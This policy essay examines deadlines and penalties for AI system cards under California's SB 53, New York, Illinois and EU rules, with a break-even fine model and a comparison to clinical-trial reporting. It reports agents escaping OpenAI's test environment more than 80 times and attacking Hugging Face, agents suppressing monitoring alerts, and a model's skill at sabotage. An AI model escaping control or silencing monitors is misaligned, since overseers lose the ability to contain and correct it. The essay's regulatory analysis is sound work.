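OpenAI published the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex on February 5, 2026. A dispute followed over whether OpenAI had followed its own framework, as SB 53 requires of large developers, but nobody accused it of publishing the card late. Five days after the card's publication, Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, described the dispute as a possible first test of the law.

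OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards once a model reached the "High" level in cybersecurity, meant to stop the model from deceiving its developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High, but The Midas Project alleged that the company had released it without these safeguards.

OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, although it also called the wording "ambiguous". It had explained in the card that it meant to require the extra safeguards only for a model with High cyber skills "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability, based on indirect tests and the judgment of its own experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. It acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

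Calvin read the documents and did not find the wording ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's previous, weaker model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks alone, and that the company should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) contains evidence for both sides. The model completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, compared with 8 for GPT-5.2-Codex, and OpenAI wrote that this suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". But the model solved none of the challenges in Irregular's harder test of multi-stage attacks. Apollo Research found that it was strong at sabotaging another model when told to, though it rarely deceived anyone covertly.

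OpenAI also treated two similar uncertainties differently. It rated the model High in cybersecurity without definitive evidence because it could not rule that level out. It had no definitive test for autonomy either, but concluded that the model fell short of High. If it had applied its cybersecurity standard to autonomy, it would probably have had to add the safeguards.

OpenAI may well have intended the meaning it described, but readers learned of it on the day the model came out, in the same document as the results. A law could settle such disputes by holding a company to the stricter reading of any ambiguous sentence in its framework. This would give companies a reason to write clearly, and they could still correct a badly worded sentence before the next model.

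In February, the attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation. In *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*, Hirst and Hossain report that Attorney General Rob Bonta now plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". In September, he opened a formal investigation of the break-in at Hugging Face and served OpenAI with a subpoena.

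In *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office adds that Bonta's department is monitoring the whole industry's compliance with California laws. Those laws could include SB 53, but the announcement mentions neither SB 53 nor GPT-5.3-Codex. The office appears to have made no public finding on The Midas Project's allegation.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

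California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16, 2026, the day before the company published its card for GPT-6.2. The case concerns the July attack on Hugging Face, which lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. Bonta alleges in the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

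He also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and misled the public about its controls. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents.

California's suit against OpenAI rests on two older laws, and the complaint's caption does not list SB 53. The state's Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful, unfair, or fraudulent" business practices, as Bonta's office explained in *California AG’s Legal Advisory on the Application of Existing Laws to AI*. Public nuisance law lets the state act against conduct that endangers the community. Neither law requires companies to publish a system card. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* and CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* describe claims about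 unsafe testing and misleading assurances, not about a late or missing card.

SB 53's publication rules would have fit the facts poorly, because at least one of the two models involved had no outside users. But the Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful" practices, which would include failing to publish a required transparency report. Bonta could therefore use that law to add a publication claim to this case or bring one in another.

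California wants the court to order safer testing, impose civil penalties and make OpenAI give up any profits from the challenged practices, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since July and said the company would keep working with Attorney General Rob Bonta's office.

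The lawsuit gives companies a reason not to describe their safeguards too favourably in system cards, since they could now face a claim of deception whatever SB 53 requires. But Bonta also cites OpenAI's own October report that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts, which gives companies another reason to prefer vague cards. A publication rule should leave a company worse off in court for omitting a disclosure than for making an unflattering one, for example by letting a judge reduce the penalty for a fault the company had already reported accurately.

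### The penalties

Under SB 53, a large developer can owe up to $1 million per violation for failing to publish a required document, making a misleading statement about catastrophic risk or departing from its framework. ZwillGen describes the penalty as applying to large developers, so a company with revenue of $500 million or less appears to face no SB 53 fine for a missing report, even though it must publish the seven basic items.

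The bill New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but the version that takes effect in 2027 lowers those limits to $1 million and $3 million. The Illinois act sets penalties in its own enforcement section, and the amounts may not match New York's. It also requires yearly audits from 2028, which should make breaches easier to find.

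In the EU, the Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can do so if the provider breaks the AI Act, withholds information the Commission has requested or refuses it access to a model. The Code of Practice is voluntary, so a late Model Report is not automatically a finable breach, but the Commission can consider a provider's commitments under the code when it sets a fine.

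California's Unfair Competition Law has a much smaller penalty, up to $2,500 per violation, but courts can count violations in ways that multiply it. If a judge counted each misled subscriber as a separate violation, 400 subscribers could bring the total to SB 53's $1 million.

### When a fine makes waiting worthwhile

Suppose a developer is ready to launch but needs another week to finish its card. It can wait, or it can launch now and publish late. The example uses these assumptions, all invented:

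1. The company's revenue is $26 billion a year, or $500 million a week.
2. The new model raises weekly revenue by 4%, or $20 million.
3. Half of that goes on running the model, so launching a week earlier is worth $10 million.
4. The company never recovers this money if it waits.
5. There is a 10% chance that a regulator notices the late card, sues and wins the maximum fine.
6. A late card costs the company nothing else.

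With SB 53's cap of $1 million and a 10% chance of being fined, the expected fine is $100,000, while launching early is worth $10 million. The company would gain more than it paid even if the fine were certain. If a court counted each of the seven late days as a separate violation, the maximum total would be $7 million, which is still less than the gain from launching early.

If the fine multiplied by the chance of enforcement is larger than the gain from launching early, a developer is better off waiting to launch until its system card is ready. The break-even fine is therefore the gain divided by the chance of enforcement.

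| Chance of enforcement | Break-even fine | Share of annual revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $200 million | 0.77% |
| 10% | $100 million | 0.38% |
| 25% | $40 million | 0.15% |
| 50% | $20 million | 0.08% |
| 100% | $10 million | 0.04% |

The maximum EU fine for this company would be $780 million, nearly eight times the break-even fine at a 10% chance of having to pay. Even a 1.3% chance of paying the maximum would make waiting worthwhile. The Commission might impose much less, and if it fined the company a tenth of the maximum, the chance would have to be about 13%.

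The second assumption is the least certain, since nobody outside the company knows what a week is worth. If the model raised revenue by only 0.5%, the gain would be $1.25 million and the break-even fine at a 10% chance of being fined would be $12.5 million, still well above the caps in California and New York. If bad publicity from a late card cost the company $4 million in lost customers, the net gain would be $6 million and the break-even fine would fall from $100 million to $60 million.

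If the regulator could recover the $10 million profit as well as impose a fine, the break-even fine would fall only to $90 million, because the company would still keep the profit nine times out of ten.

A flat cap on fines also deters the smallest companies it covers the most. With the same percentages, a developer with revenue of $600 million gains only about $230,000 from an early launch, so a 23% chance of a $1 million fine is enough to make it wait. A fine set as a share of revenue would deter both companies equally.

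The example leaves out companies that have finished their tests and written their cards. They gain nothing by publishing late, so even a small fine or an awkward question from a reporter should be enough to get them to publish. The caps on fines are too low to have that effect on companies that would have to delay a launch to comply, and a mandatory waiting period would put every company in that position.

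### A deadline that officials rarely enforced

American law on clinical trials shows what can happen when breaches are easy to see and nobody penalises them. A 2007 act requires the sponsors of many drug and device trials to post their results on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register, generally within a year of collecting the main data. The Food and Drug Administration can seek fines of up to $10,000 a day, since raised for inflation, from sponsors that do not comply after a warning. The National Institutes of Health can withhold grant money.

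Compliance was poor from the start. *Compliance with Results Reporting at ClinicalTrials.gov* (Anderson et al., 2015) examined 13,327 trials that the act probably covered. Sponsors reported results within a year of a trial's completion for 13.4% of them, and at any time during the study period for 38.3%.

A regulation that took effect in 2017 clarified the duty to report trial results. In *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) checked 4,209 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had met the deadline for 40.9% and reported late for another 22.9%. Compliance had stopped improving by the middle of 2018. When the study came out, the FDA had not fined any sponsor, though about 2,500 of these trials had missed the deadline. The FDA sent its first formal notice of noncompliance in April 2021, more than 13 years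 after Congress passed the act.

Given that record, the example's 10% chance of enforcement looks too high. The register made breaches visible, and DeVito and colleagues' group ran a public website that listed overdue trials by sponsor, but this was not enough without an agency willing to act.

The comparison has limits. The FDA faced thousands of trials, many run by universities with no staff to handle the paperwork, while an AI regulator would have to check perhaps a few dozen releases a year from a handful of rich companies. Sponsors with many trials were also far more likely to comply than those with few, so experience seems to help, and leading AI developers should be good at this because they release models often. But an AI company may gain a week's lead over its competitors by publishing late, whereas a university usually gains nothing by reporting late.

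An automatic penalty is the best protection against an inactive regulator. A law could impose a fixed daily charge starting the day after a model is released without a card, and require the company to prove that it does not owe the money. The regulator would then need to act only to waive the charge.

### Could rivals enforce a deadline themselves?

Competitors have the strongest motive to monitor one another. They can check the date and contents of a rival's card, test its public model and compare the results with the card. They cannot see how long the rival tested, which results it left out or what it uses internally, so any private arrangement between competitors would be much better at detecting late cards than dishonest ones.

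Developers have few good ways to respond when a rival publishes a system card late or not at all. A company can criticise the rival in public, but customers may discount criticism from a competitor. It can advertise that its own cards are on time, but this works only if customers care. It can stop sharing safety research with the rival or testing its models, but this also makes everyone less safe. Releasing its own models without waiting for their cards would hurt the rival most, but it would also harm the public.

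The threat can still work if companies expect many more releases. Suppose each company is $3 million better off per release when all of them publish on time than when none does, because incidents are rarer and customers trust the industry more. Suppose also that one lapse ends the arrangement for good, and that each company values a gain from the next release at 90% of the same gain now, from the one after at 81%, and so on. The future benefits of keeping the arrangement total $27 million (3 × 0.9 / 0.1), more than the $10 million a company would gain by launching early, so it waits.

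If the company values each release at only 70% of the one before, perhaps because it is short of cash or expects to fall behind, the future is worth $7 million (3 × 0.7 / 0.3) and it launches. These figures are invented, but companies with the least to lose later should generally be the most likely to lapse, and the arrangement depends on every company complying.

One company's lapse then makes waiting less attractive to the rest. They fall a week behind the company that did not wait, and they no longer get the full benefit of a trustworthy industry. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows this kind of response. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, but it promised to confirm first that the risks had changed and to announce the adjustment.

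Between March and July 2025, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI each released a model with a missing, late or very thin card. There is no evidence that any of them was copying the others, and OpenAI published its o3 card on time during this period. But by July a company could point to three well-known rivals that had done something similar, which may have made its own lapse easier to excuse.

Misunderstandings about what counts as a release could also make the arrangement collapse. When Google called its model "experimental", it could claim that no card was due yet, while a competitor could see a broken promise and skip its own card in response. The companies would need to agree on a definition in advance, and to forgive a first lapse if the company at fault corrects it within a few days.

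Competition law limits what AI developers can agree. A joint promise to publish safety reports should be fairly safe, but a private deal on when to launch, or a boycott of a company that breaks the deal, could look like a cartel.

A deposit would avoid some of these problems. Each company could place money with an independent trustee, who would pay it to a charity if the company released a model without a card. Anyone can compare the model's release date with the card's publication date, so the chance of losing the money might be 90% instead of 10%, and the break-even deposit in the example falls from $100 million to about $11 million. Companies would still have to join voluntarily, and the company most tempted to release a model without a card would be the least likely to join.

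Large developers sometimes ask for regulation, perhaps because a company already paying for safeguards is better off if its rivals have to pay for them too. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reported that OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, wanted it extended to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation. OpenAI said its own stronger safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

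Darren Kimura, who runs AI Squared, which sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could protect established developers from smaller ones but might also be necessary. That protection would be modest under a publication deadline, because writing a card costs a small developer far less than monitoring every training run.
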